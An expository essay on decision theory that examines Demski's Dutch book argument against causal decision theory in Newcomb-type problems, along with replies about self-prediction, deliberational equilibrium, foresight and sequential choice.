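- The agent prefers a to the other original acts. If it does a and keeps B, it can expect s × (cdt(a) − E(U | do(Act = a))). But E(U | do(Act = a)) is cdt(a) by definition, so the expected payment is zero. Selling brings in d, which is better.
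- The agent prefers some other act. B will then be void and pay nothing, so selling again brings in d more than keeping.

Either way, CDT recommends selling. The bookie then holds the bet he issued, so neither side owes the other anything on it. The agent has paid 2d and received d, for a net loss of d.

The agent sells in both cases, so the bookie does not have to guess what the agent will do. He needs only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a) to set his terms, and the agent knows all three. The bookie therefore meets the usual standard for what a bookie may know.

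B also deals with the difficulty that the cosmic ray exposed. In his 2019 reply to Diffractor, Demski had wondered whether the bets could be balanced so that they didn't make one act more attractive than another. Subtracting U from cdt(a) does this at the moment of choice. Under CDT, holding B adds nothing to the value of any act, and selling it adds the same d to all of them, so the act that was best without the bets is still best with them.

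### The bet in Newcomb's problem

In the small Newcomb problem, one box holds $1 and the other holds either $10 or nothing. Let a be two-boxing, and suppose the agent's credence that it will two-box is 1/2. Then cdt(a) is 6 and edt(a) is 1, a gap of 5. Since the causal value is higher, s is +1, and if the agent two-boxes, B pays $6 minus whatever the agent gets from the boxes.

Before the choice, the agent reasons that if it two-boxes, the perfect predictor will have foreseen this and left the big box empty. It would then get $1 from the boxes, and B would pay $5. With a credence of 1/2 in two-boxing, it values B at $2.50, and the bookie charges $2.

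When the agent chooses, CDT treats the contents of the big box as settled, with an even chance that it is full. If the agent two-boxes, B pays 6 − 1 = $5 when the big box is empty and 6 − 11 = −$5 when it is full, for an average of $0. The bookie offers to buy B back for $1.

| | Causal value of the boxes | Causal value with B kept | Causal value with B sold for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $5 | $5 | $6 |
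| Two-boxing | $6 | $6 | $7 |

The agent two-boxes and sells B back for $1. It paid $2 for B and gets $1 from the boxes, so it ends up with nothing. Without the side bets, it would have ended up with $1. The bet it sold would have paid $5, because a perfect predictor leaves the big box empty for a two-boxer.

The loss is measured against doing the same act without the side bets. An agent that one-boxed and sold B would leave with $10 − $2 + $1 = $9, which is $1 less than one-boxing pays on its own. Losses from a Dutch book in a horse race are measured the same way, without counting the bettor's other income. As with the $0.20 fee in the Adversarial Offer, the agent could have avoided the loss by declining to deal.

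The bookie could also have chosen one-boxing as the act a. Its causal value is 5 and its evidential value is 10, so s is −1 and B pays the agent's takings minus $5 if the agent one-boxes. Before the choice, this bet is also worth 1/2 × 5 = $2.50. During the choice, the agent sees it as an even chance of winning or losing $5, and sells it as before.

The bookie can take more from an agent that is less sure what it will choose. If q is the agent's credence that it will two-box, the causal value of two-boxing is 1 + 10(1 − q), the gap is 10(1 − q), and B is worth 10q(1 − q) before the choice. This value peaks at $2.50 when q = 1/2, and falls to $0.90 at q = 0.9 and about $0.10 at q = 0.99. It is zero at q = 0, because the agent expects no payment, and at q = 1, because there is no gap left to bet on. A causal theorist who is confident of her own choices can therefore lose little to this bookie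 in Newcomb's problem. Similarly, Demski notes in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that for a fixed gap the loss is proportional to the probability of the act. Agents can thus hold expectations that differ from the evidential ones about acts they will almost certainly not perform, and lose almost nothing.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs four premises.

1. Just before choosing, the agent gives the act a a positive probability.
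2. The agent values B by its conditional credences before the choice and by causal ones during it.
3. The agent's credences do not shift between the two offers.
4. The bets leave the agent's act, and the probabilities of its acts, as they were in the original problem.

If the agent gave a no credence, edt(a) would be undefined, and the agent would not pay anything for a bet it was sure would be void. The argument depends heavily on the requirement that the agent be unsure of its own act. Even a follower of EDT would lose $1 on the same two offers if she began with a credence of 1/2 in two-boxing. She would buy B for $2, decide to one-box, and sell the now worthless bet for $1. She seems to lose because she did not foresee that, as a follower of EDT, she would one-box, and a causal theorist may suspect that the CDT agent loses for the same kind of reason.

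The change in how the agent values B follows from CDT. Buying B before the choice has no influence on the boxes or on what the agent will do later, so CDT lets the agent treat its later act as one more uncertain fact, as the buyer in the Adversarial Offer did on Monday. The agent ignores what the act would indicate about the boxes only during the choice. The proof works even if CDT is only a rule for choosing and nobody has to believe in the even chance of a full box that it uses for two-boxing. Selling B is part of an option, and a follower of CDT ranks whole options by their causal values.

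This premise also requires the agent to value B by what the bet will pay, and to ignore that the agent will soon sell B for half the price. An agent who foresaw the buy-back could decline to buy. The traveller in Damascus could not escape by declining the side bet, because his bookie made the later offer whether or not he had taken it. The 2020 version is more general than its predecessor but lacks this protection against an agent with foresight.

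The agent's credences must stay the same because the contract states cdt(a) as a number. Suppose the agent decides to two-box after buying B, and its credence in two-boxing rises from 1/2 to 1. It is now sure that the big box is empty, and the causal value of two-boxing has fallen from 6 to 1. The figure in the contract is still 6, so B looks certain to pay $5. The agent will not sell it back for $1, and the bookie loses money.

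The last premise rules out side effects of the bets, especially the possibility that holding B gives the agent a new reason to do a. The proof guarantees that B provides no such reason at the moment of choice. For the earlier decision whether to buy B, Demski stipulates that the purchase changes nothing else. He needs only that the two versions of a, one with B kept and one with B sold, together have the probability that a had originally. He points out that ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same kind of assumption. He suggests keeping the stakes small, perhaps a thousandth of their original size, so that they matter less to the agent than whatever else depends on its choice.

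### A constraint on counterfactuals

Demski uses "CDT" more broadly than most philosophers, for any theory that ranks acts by counterfactual expectations, however the counterfactuals are defined. They can follow physical causes, as in the calculation that gives one-boxing a value of 5. They can also follow logical connections, so that if the agent's reasoning had led to a different act, the predictor's copy of that reasoning would have come out differently too. The proof uses only the fact that cdt(a) differs from edt(a).

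A theory of this second kind can avoid the Dutch book. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a hypothesis under which one-boxing would bring $10 and two-boxing would bring $1, because the prediction would have matched the act in either case. These are also the evidential values, so B has no gap to exploit, even though the agent reached them by asking what would happen if it took each act. The argument threatens the familiar physical reading, and any other reading that departs from the conditional expectations for an act the agent might really do.

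Demski therefore concludes that the two expectations must agree, but he does not infer that EDT is right. He compares the requirement to the laws of probability, which constrain credences without fixing the probability of rain. Similarly, he thinks agents may hold a wide range of counterfactual beliefs, subject to a few rules of coherence. One very weak rule is that if B would bring about A, and B is true, then A must be true. It restricts only what agents may believe about the act they actually perform, so a two-boxer can still believe anything about what one-boxing would have paid. Demski calls a theory with little more than this rule "permissive CDT" and holds that the buy-back argument refutes it. He reports that his colleague Sam, who had favoured such a theory, eventually accepted the argument.

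An agent can satisfy the stronger requirement without calculating its counterfactuals from its conditional credences. Demski wants to keep the two distinct because he thinks EDT goes wrong in a problem called Troll Bridge. Agreement between the counterfactual and conditional expectations favours one-boxing when the predictor is perfect, but not always. If the predictor knows no more than the agent does about what the agent will do, the act gives the agent no new evidence about the big box. The conditional and physical expectations then both favour two-boxing by the $1 in the small box, so the bookie has no bet to sell.

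## Probabilities for one's own acts

Demski's bookie makes money only from an agent that is unsure what it will do, because the bet B is worth nothing to an agent that is certain either way. A causal theorist can therefore answer the buy-back argument by denying that a rational agent is ever unsure of its own act just before choosing.

### Agents that know what they will do

An agent that follows CDT knows its own credences and utilities, and knows that it will do whichever act has the highest cdt, so it should be able to work out which act it will choose. That act then has probability 1 and every other act has probability 0, which leaves the bookie no bets to sell. Demski grants this, and his argument then supports only a modest requirement. If the agent already knows that it will do a, supposing an intervention that makes it do a should not change its other credences.

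Two-boxing is compatible with this requirement. An agent who is certain she will two-box disagrees with EDT only about the value of one-boxing, and she won't pay for a bet that is void unless she one-boxes, because she is certain it will be void.

If agents always know their own acts, the usual causal account of Death in Damascus fails. Each city looks worse to the traveller once he is sure of choosing it, so he cannot both follow CDT and know where he will go. Causal theorists usually leave him undecided, which gives the bookie the gap he needs for an act with positive probability. Demski says he does not know how a causal theorist would maintain that agents always know their acts.

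The traveller resembles Bob, a character in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), who tries to do the opposite of whatever a prediction machine shows him. Either the machine's prediction is wrong or Bob fails to defy it. The puzzle also arises if Bob is good at predicting himself and inclined to defy his own predictions.

Demski suggests securing the premise by building some of this defiance into the agent. Under the "chicken rule", an agent refuses to take any act that it can prove it will take. If its logic is sound, it can never prove what it will do. If it also gives probability 0 only to what it has refuted, every act keeps a nonzero probability. He also considers a small amount of forced random exploration, or a principle that agents should regard themselves as free. He admits that he is speculating about how widely the argument applies.

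### Where the uncertainty comes from

Alex Mennen objected to Demski that the source of the uncertainty matters. If a random device sometimes overrides the agent's choice, every act has positive probability, but the bookie can still lose.

The small Newcomb problem can illustrate this. An agent intends to two-box, but one time in a hundred a device makes it one-box instead, and the predictor foresees these cases too. The agent's credence in one-boxing is 0.01, so cdt(one-box) is $0.10 while edt(one-box) is $10. If the agent one-boxes, bet B pays the agent's takings minus $0.10. Before the choice, B is worth 0.01 × $9.90, or about 10 cents. The bookie sells B for 8 cents and offers 4 cents to buy it back.

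The agent chooses to two-box and sell B, and 99 times in 100 it does so and loses 4 cents. In the remaining case the device takes over, and if no sale goes through, the agent one-boxes while still holding B and collects $9.90. Its average gain is then about 6 cents, so this is not a Dutch book. The agent sells B only when B is worthless, and B's value came from the case where the device takes over.

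The bookie could let the agent decide in advance what to do with B if the device takes over. Mennen replies that the agent would then keep B, because $0.10 is the value of one-boxing *by choice*. When the device makes the agent one-box, the agent has done nothing to separate its act from the prediction, so it should expect the big box to be full.

His other objection concerns an agent that is unsure of its act because it expects to learn something first. By the time it acts, such an agent knows what it will do, and its causal expectations may have changed since it bought B. If the contract states the earlier value of cdt(a), the agent may find that B is now worth keeping, as a two-boxer does if she makes up her mind after buying it. If the contract refers to the value of cdt(a) at the moment of choice, the agent won't buy B at all. It knows that B will be void if it does not do a. It also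 knows that if it knowingly does a, the two expectations will agree and B will pay nothing on average.

### Demski's replies

Demski answers first that CDT is a norm. Researchers at his institute tend to treat a decision theory as a program that an agent runs, whereas academic philosophers treat it as a standard for what any agent should do, including agents who do not normally meet it. Causal theorists themselves use a well-known example that seems to need such an agent. In it, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, so smoking is a sign of cancer but does not cause it. It is hard to see how the lesion could influence someone who always followed a decision theory. If CDT must advise people who do not always follow it, it must also advise agents who are unsure of their acts, and Demski argues that it advises them to complete the Dutch book.

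This reply is weak for the agent with the random device. CDT ranks one-boxing and selling B above one-boxing and keeping B, but this agent never one-boxes by choice, so it never acts on that ranking. The reply is stronger for somebody who is torn between the boxes and gives each act a credence of 1/2. She can use advice, and CDT recommends selling if it ranks her options by her current credences.

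Demski's second answer is that an agent with limited computing power may not know what it will do even if its choice is fully determined. He has in mind logical induction, a theory of belief for bounded reasoners that treats credences as market prices. An agent with such credences can be uncertain which act will turn out to have the highest expected utility. Demski thinks it is often unrealistic to require an agent to know its own deterministic choices, much as it would be to require it to know every theorem.

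This source of uncertainty fits the buy-back argument better than random exploration or expected news. The agent can hold credences until it chooses, apply CDT to them once, and act on the result before revising them. But Mennen's second objection applies again if working out the choice counts as learning something and the agent has time to take that into account.

Demski conjectures that over a long series of choices that a bounded agent can compute efficiently, the expectations that CDT and EDT assign to an act should converge if the act's probability stays above some fixed level. He does not claim that the agent must avoid every loss. If the agent is patient and does not fear irreversible mistakes, a persistent gap between the two expectations gives it a reason to try the act and find out which is right. An agent that does fear such mistakes may never try the act, and Demski accepts that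 its two expectations may then differ forever.

### Acts with probability zero

Demski also gives a weaker result for acts that the agent is certain it will not do. This result needs some rule to supply a value for edt(a), and it reverses the payments. The bookie pays the agent a little to take on a bet and later charges the agent to get out of it.

In the small Newcomb problem, take a two-boxer who is certain of her choice, and let the rule set edt(one-box) at $10. The bookie gives her a cent to accept a contract under which, if she one-boxes, she receives her takings minus $5. During the choice, he offers to cancel the contract for $1. She is sure that the big box is empty, so CDT gives her options these values:

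| | Contract kept | Contract cancelled for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | −$5 | −$1 |
| Two-boxing | $1 | $0 |

She two-boxes, keeps the void contract and is a cent richer, so the bookie has lost. But of the two ways of one-boxing, CDT prefers the one in which she has given the bookie 99 cents for nothing. Demski calls this moderately damning. A two-boxer need not agree, because she believes the big box would have been empty if she had taken it alone, and on that belief paying $1 to escape a $5 debt is sensible. The result will trouble only someone who already thinks the evidential figure of $10 is right.

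### Predicting one's own choice

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a deliberating person can have credences about what she will decide. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who says he will gamble away a windfall. He agrees there are better uses for the money but insists that he is only predicting his behaviour, on good evidence. Something seems wrong with his attitude, because he treats a decision that is his to make as a matter for speculation.

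The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. As his opponent Wlodek Rabinowicz words them, the weak thesis is that a deliberating agent never gives an option probability 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives her options no probabilities at all. The weak thesis would help Demski's argument because it rules out an agent that already knows its choice. The strong thesis would contradict his premise that an agent assigns probabilities to its own options.

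Levi argues for the strong thesis with a bet. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and somebody offers her a bet that pays $1 if she does a. She can combine either act with taking or refusing the bet. At any price below $1, doing a and taking the bet is better than doing a without it, so her fair price is $1. If fair prices measure credences, she is certain that she will do a. But then she no longer regards b as something she might do, so she has nothing left to choose. The same reasoning applies whenever some options are worse than others. The principles of rational choice would then never rule out any option, because the only options left would be those they already permit.

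Rabinowicz replied that someone who doubts whether she will do a may well refuse to pay $1 for the bet, since at best she would break even. Levi answered that a deliberating agent has no such doubt about the combination of a and the bet, because she can choose it. If she is offered the bet "on its own" and cannot choose whether to do a, she is no longer deliberating. Levi thought that credences about one's own options are useless if they cannot be used to set prices or calculate expected utilities, though he did not claim that they are incoherent. Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that such probabilities play no role in a decision.

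Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Ramsey's method of measuring belief by betting. A prize for performing an act is one more benefit of performing it, so the agent's response shows what she prefers but not how likely she thinks the act is.

James Joyce accepts that bets can't measure an agent's credences about her own acts, but denies that this makes those credences illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bet on one's own act may change the act's probability, as a thermometer may change the temperature of the liquid it measures. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Joyce replies to Levi that CDT does not force agents to predict their own acts, but that beliefs about those acts are essential to seeing oneself as free. He considers these beliefs self-fulfilling, because as the agent comes to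 think one option is better, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and her confidence is evidence that she will. She may therefore set aside other evidence about her likely choice. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her act that outweighs earlier correlations between acts and states.

Liu and Price consider much of this dispute terminological, since Ramsey would have called Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs intentions. They also imagine a phone assistant that estimates what its owner will do from his shopping and restaurant bookings. If its estimates count among his credences, he has credences about his current options, but nothing of interest follows. They defend Levi's thesis against Alan Hájek, another of its critics, by arguing that it is an instance of a familiar pattern in how we answer questions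 about ourselves. When people ask me whether I believe that it is raining, I consider the weather and not my state of mind. Likewise, when I ask myself what I am going to do, I consider what to do.

Timing matters more than terminology for the buy-back argument. Nearly everyone in this dispute allows credences about one's *future* choices. Ramsey thought that one could wonder "Shall I be able to keep it up?", and Joyce lets agents ignore the evidence only about the choice they are now making. If the bookie sells B before the agent starts to deliberate about a, Levi has no objection to the price.

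He can object at the second offer, when the agent compares acts by their causal values. To value two-boxing at $6, she needs a credence that the big box is full, and with a perfect predictor this equals her credence that she will one-box. Levi goes further and concludes that a case is not a proper decision problem if the agent must have credences about her own acts. He thinks this counts against both CDT and the standard form of EDT, and that Newcomb's problem does not set the two against each other. A causal theorist can do without such credences in Newcomb's problem, but not in the Adversarial Offer, where the case for buying depends on them.

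Ahmed discusses a related response in chapter 8 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Some philosophers hold that a deliberating agent should treat her act as evidentially independent of the past. If they are right, two-boxing is no evidence that the opaque box is empty, so EDT recommends it too, and the bookie has no difference between the theories to exploit. The best argument Ahmed finds for this view assumes that, for a deliberating agent, "what will I do?" is the same question as "what should I do?". A gambling addict's past lapses are evidence that she will gamble, but they give her no reason to gamble. If the two questions are the same, she can't use the lapses to answer "what will I do?" either. Ahmed replies that "I will" can express a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be insensitive to the evidence.

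Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, also rejects the independence view, but he doubts that the two questions were ever equivalent. They differ at the start of deliberation, and can still differ at the end for an agent who doubts her own rationality. He also does not think the gambler is the relevant case. Decision theory requires only that one-boxing be more likely on the *hypothesis* that the predictor foresaw it, and a mere hypothesis does not make anyone more inclined to one-box.

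### Deliberating to an equilibrium

If an agent may have credences about her own act, she should presumably revise them as she deliberates. In *Dicing with death*, for example, as soon as the traveller in Damascus leans towards staying, the causal values he began with are out of date.

Ratifiability, the test that Schwarz applied to the Adversarial Offer, takes account of this. Richard Jeffrey, who founded EDT in its standard form, proposed evaluating a decision by comparing the options using the probabilities the agent would have once she had finally made it. He hoped that the test would make EDT recommend two-boxing. An agent who has finally decided to one-box expects $10 but sees that taking both boxes would bring $11, so her decision fails the test. An agent who has finally decided to two-box expects $1 and would get $0 if she switched, so her decision passes. Paul Weirich and William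 Harper built the test into CDT, using causal expected utilities. They supposed that the agent performs the act, rather than only decides on it, because a decision and its execution can have different consequences.

Brian Skyrms described deliberation as a process in which the agent calculates the causal value of each act from her present credences, becomes more confident that she will choose the acts that look better, and repeats this until another round would change nothing. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always looks better by $1, so her credence in it rises to 1 and the gap between the two expectations closes. In Death in Damascus, her credence ends up divided equally between the cities.

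Frank Arntzenius and Joyce accept that rational deliberation may end in such a divided state, from which the agent somehow acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius thinks that foreseeable regret about the act counts against its rationality, and Joyce does not. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an option.

Psycho Insurance, Ahmed's last example in chapter 8, tests these ideas. An agent can press a button or leave it. Pressing costs her $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw it and pays her $1 if he did not. Afterwards she can bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it was wrong. Ahmed assumes that she will take the bet.

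| | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Leave the button, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |

If her credence that he predicted pressing is above 1/2, pressing has the higher causal value, and she is sure to lose $0.50. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book against CDT.

Schwarz replies that the credence should not stay there. The problem appears to have three equilibria, in which the agent is sure that she will press, sure that she won't, or evenly divided. If the predictor can foresee how indecision ends, these are worth −$0.50, +$0.50 and $0. Schwarz's preferred form of CDT requires the best equilibrium, so she does not press, whatever credence she started with. This requirement is a substantive addition to the theory, because under Skyrms's process an agent who began with a credence of 0.7 that the predictor foresaw pressing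 would drift towards pressing, which looks better to her at every step.

A version of CDT that accepts any equilibrium might also escape. An agent who is certain that she will press is also certain that the predictor foresaw it. If she did not press after all, she might conclude that he had been wrong, refuse the bet and finish with $0, which is better than losing $0.50. Pressing would then not be stable. Schwarz does not think it is obvious whether she should lose confidence in the predictor in this way when she imagines acting differently.

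No act in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable, so the buyer can be stable only when he is undecided between B1 and B2. If the seller always puts an extra cent in B1, the buyer's credence that she predicted B1 rises to about 0.502, and the boxes look equally good to him again.

Choosing between the boxes by tossing an unpredictable coin would be ratifiable. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that it is no longer ratifiable if the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts that the buyer will randomise, because a buyer who knows he will randomise would then prefer to buy nothing.

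If the seller can foresee which box a buyer divided between the two will buy, the buyer's equilibrium also exposes him to Demski's bookie. Suppose he gives each purchase a credence of 1/2, and the seller errs only by mistaking one box for the other. The causal value of buying B1 is then $0.50 and its conditional value is −$0.25. A bet B on that gap is worth 1/2 × $0.75, or about 37 cents, before he chooses, but CDT values it at nothing while he is choosing. The bookie can therefore sell it to him for 30 cents beforehand and buy it back for 15 as he chooses. His credences do not shift between the two offers, because he has already finished deliberating. Deliberation protects a causal theorist from this buy-back argument in Newcomb's problem by making her certain that she will two-box, but it leaves the buyer in the Adversarial Offer with the steady uncertainty that the argument requires.

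## Foresight and the change of view between two choices

A buyer who is divided between B1 and B2 would not pay 30 cents for a bet that he knew he would soon sell back for 15. Demski (2020) prices B as if the agent would keep it, so the argument works only on agents that don't know about the buy-back offer or that mispredict their own response to it. Relying on surprise would be awkward for Demski, who says the agent knows everything the bookie knows.

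### A bookie who comes back after a refusal

The objection is older than Demski's argument. Patrick Maher, partly inspired by Levi, raised it against a diachronic Dutch book that David Lewis devised in support of conditionalisation. Conditionalisation is the rule that an agent who learns e should replace its credence in A with its old conditional credence P(A | e). Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, defended Lewis with a reply that also helps Demski.

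Suppose an agent thinks that tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the probability of rain given a bad forecast is 0.8. But everyone knows that if she hears a bad forecast, she will raise her credence in rain only to 0.6. Today the bookie sells her three bets at prices she considers fair. She pays 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the forecast is bad and it rains, 40 cents for one that pays 80 cents if the forecast is good, and 10 cents for one that pays 20 cents if the forecast is bad. If the forecast is good, she collects 80 cents, having paid 90. If it is bad, she collects 20 cents, and the bookie then pays her 60 cents for a promise of $1 if it rains. If it does rain, her first bet pays the $1 she owes, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens.

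Maher argued that she would foresee this and refuse to bet today. Skyrms replies that even if she refuses, the bookie can still trade with her later. After a bad forecast, he can offer her 60 cents for a promise of $1 if it rains, and she will accept. By her present credences, that promise will cost her 80 cents on average, so she expects to lose 20 cents if the forecast is bad, or 10 cents overall. Refusing today is no better than betting, and the bookie can make betting strictly better by giving her a tiny discount on each bet. If he shares her original credences and conditionalises, he will be willing to make the later offer, because he values the promise at 80 cents and pays only 60.

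Demski's bookie can do the same, as his predecessor did with the traveller in Damascus. The following calculation is in neither Demski's 2020 argument nor Skyrms's paper, but it needs only Skyrms's idea and Demski's bet. During the choice, the bookie offers d for B whether or not he has already sold it. An agent that holds B gives it back. An agent that never bought B can issue it, which means taking d and promising to make B's payments. CDT values B at nothing during the choice, so the promise seems free and the agent accepts, whichever act it prefers. Before the first offer, an agent that foresees all this compares

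buy: −2d + d = −d,
do not buy: d − P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|.

Buying is better whenever P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)| is more than 2d. Demski used the same condition to set the price, so an agent with foresight buys B in the same cases as an agent without it. In the Newcomb example, d is $1 and B is worth $2.50 before the choice, so buying B leads to −$1 and not buying it leads to 1 − 2.50 = −$1.50. For the buyer divided between two boxes, buying leads to −15 cents and not buying leads to 15 − 37.5 = −22.5 cents. Both agents would prefer to refuse both offers and lose nothing, but they know they will accept the second.

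The repair exposes the bookie to some risk. If the customer in the Newcomb example refused B and later issued it to him for $1, he would lose the dollar if she one-boxed, because B would be void, and gain $4 if she two-boxed. If he considers the two choices equally likely, he expects to gain $1.50, so he has reason to come back after a refusal, although a follower of CDT never makes him do so.

The agent also has to foresee that it will sell B without foreseeing which act it will choose. If a two-boxer knows she will two-box, the bookie has no gap to bet on. This combination is natural for the divided buyer, because he knows that he will sell the bet whichever box he takes. Foresight does save the follower of EDT who lost $1 earlier by giving two-boxing a credence of 1/2. Once she realises that she will one-box, she declines B, accepts $1 from the bookie for a promise that becomes void when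 she one-boxes, and ends up $1 ahead.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling a series of choices, and a money pump shows how they differ. A collector prefers item A to item B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A. A trader offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at a cent per trade.

A *myopic* collector considers each swap on its own. She accepts all three and ends up with her original A, three cents poorer. A *sophisticated* collector predicts her later choices and reasons backwards from them. If she swapped C for B, she would then swap B for A, so the second trade is really a choice between C and A, and she prefers C. She therefore makes only the first swap and ends up with C, one cent poorer.

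Rabinowicz pointed out in 2000 that sophistication does not help if the trader is persistent. Suppose the trader visits three times and each time offers the next item in the cycle for whatever she then owns. On the last visit she will accept whatever he offers. On the middle visit, if she owns C, accepting leads to A and refusing leads to B, so she accepts. She also accepts, for similar reasons, if she owns A or B. On the first visit, accepting brings her back to A after three swaps, while refusing leaves her with B after two. She prefers A to B, so she accepts and loses three cents, even though she foresees the loss.

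A *resolute* collector, in the philosopher Edward McClennen's sense, plans to keep A and carries out that plan, so the persistent trader gets nothing from her. She does this even though she would accept some of the swaps if she considered them afresh.

Against Demski's persistent bookie, a myopic agent buys B because it seems worth $2.50, and a sophisticated agent buys it because refusing seems worse. Only a resolute agent can refuse both offers. CDT in its usual form does not allow for this, because when the second offer arrives, an earlier resolution to refuse it is just a fact about the past, and accepting gains the agent a dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer also doubt that people can bind themselves to whatever plan they like.

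### One act seen from two standpoints

A defender of CDT can accept the loss and deny that anyone has made a mistake. On this defence, the agent is right to value B before the choice as an observer would, and during the choice by what her act would bring about, because the two valuations are answers to different questions.

There is independent reason to think that it can be rational to disagree with one's later self. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reports a common worry that arguments from bets at different times prove too much, because they also seem to support Bas van Fraassen's Principle of Reflection. Roughly, this principle requires someone who knows what credence she will have later to adopt it now. Ulysses is a counterexample. He may expect the Sirens' song to convince him that he can safely sail towards them, but he should not believe this before he hears the song.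 A bookie who bet with him before and after the song could profit from the change in his credence.

Philosophers have tried to separate misleading arguments of this kind from sound ones. Rachael Briggs proposed the best-known test, but according to *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, it sets the standard of coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. But the comparison with Ulysses gives CDT only limited support. Ulysses can explain why his present and future judgements disagree by saying that the song will impair his judgement, whereas a causal theorist has to say that both of her judgements are sound.

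Causal theorists already give an explanation of that kind for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor bases her prediction on a brain scan at a time t. Before t, CDT recommends committing to one-boxing, and even paying to do so, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the big box. After t, CDT recommends two-boxing. Few decision theorists regard this reversal as a serious objection, because the agent can no longer influence the contents of the box after t. Evidential theorists are in a poor position to object, since EDT's recommendations also reverse in some other problems. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, on the assumptions behind these charges, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar inconsistency. A change of view between two choices is therefore not enough by itself to reject CDT.

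Oesterheld and Conitzer think the change of mind in their opt-out case is much worse. It leads to a sure loss, whereas defenders of dynamic inconsistency usually try to show that the inconsistency they defend does not. Also, nothing that happens between the two choices explains the change. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no more influence over the boxes on Monday than on Tuesday, and he learns nothing in between that bears on their contents. He values a purchase differently on the two days only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

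Their point applies even more strongly to the buy-back argument, in which the predictor has filled the boxes before either offer and only a moment separates the two. A causal theorist could answer that something does change, because the agent begins to choose, but that restates the rule under dispute. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) traces CDT's guaranteed losses to this rule. He describes it as the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are contemplating, from which evidential connections that any observer can see are either irrelevant or invisible.

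Demski rejects the defence that the agent sells B because she has learned what she is going to do. He says that she learns nothing, since no observation arrives between the offers and considering an act is not the same as knowing that one will do it. He adds that learning this would not justify the sale anyway, because she sells B whether she one-boxes or two-boxes. A man who bets on a horse and then hears that it is lame may sensibly sell the bet at a loss, because with better news he would have kept it. If he were going to sell at a loss whatever he heard, he should not have bought the bet.

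This reply works well against an agent who could simply have declined B. If the bookie comes back after she refuses, declining no longer protects her, and a causal theorist can say that buying B was the best she could do, given how she would respond later. The critic must then object to that later response or to the combination of the two choices.

### Ahmed's principle for sequences

Ahmed takes up the combination in chapter 7 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He starts from the usual argument for two-boxing, which is that an agent should not choose an act if she knows of a specific alternative that would leave her better off. Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences, on which an agent should not make a series of choices if she knows in advance of a specific alternative series that would do better. He then describes a problem, Newcomb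 Insurance, in which CDT violates the second principle, and concludes that the first is unmotivated.

The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on the prediction. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

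| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When she comes to bet, she is confident in the predictor and bets that he was right. Knowing this in advance, she may take one box or two, depending on what she thinks he predicted. Either way, she knows that she would have made $50 more, whatever he predicted, by choosing the other number of boxes and betting that he was wrong.

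In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz rejects the principle for sequences. He argues that the original principle tells an agent to make the most of her present situation, and that she controls only her present choice. On his view, she should treat her future acts like those of another person. Two defectors in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone. He admits that it seems strange for CDT's advice to depend on whether she makes the two choices together or one after the other, since nothing relevant happens in between. His explanation is that she controls both choices only when she makes them together.

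Newcomb Insurance is also a mild case. Under Schwarz's preferred form of CDT, the agent one-boxes, bets that the predictor was right and almost certainly leaves with $125. Spencer discusses a variation in which the agent is sure to lose money. The transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $50 if the predictor predicted one-boxing and a debt of $50 if he predicted two-boxing. The bets are the same. An agent who thinks both predictions equally likely, and knows that she will bet on the predictor being right, values one-boxing at −$25 and two-boxing at −$15. She therefore takes both boxes and is certain to lose $15. She could have been certain to gain $25 by one-boxing and betting that the predictor was wrong.

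Spencer thinks a perfectly rational agent can suffer this loss, because the agent's earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. Taking both boxes is better by the earlier self's credences, whatever the later self does, and betting on the predictor is better by the later self's credences, whatever the earlier self did. But the two choices together are worse, by both selves' standards, than if each self had chosen otherwise.

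Demski's repaired bet has the same form, which gives a causal theorist a better defence than the appeal to two standpoints alone. In the Newcomb example, "trade" means taking the bookie's $1 in return for giving B back or issuing it. The first figure in each cell is the bets' value to the agent before she chooses, and the second is their causal value while she is choosing.

| | Later self trades | Later self refuses |
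|---|---|---|
| Earlier self buys B | −$1, −$1 | $0.50, −$2 |
| Earlier self declines B | −$1.50, $1 | $0, $0 |

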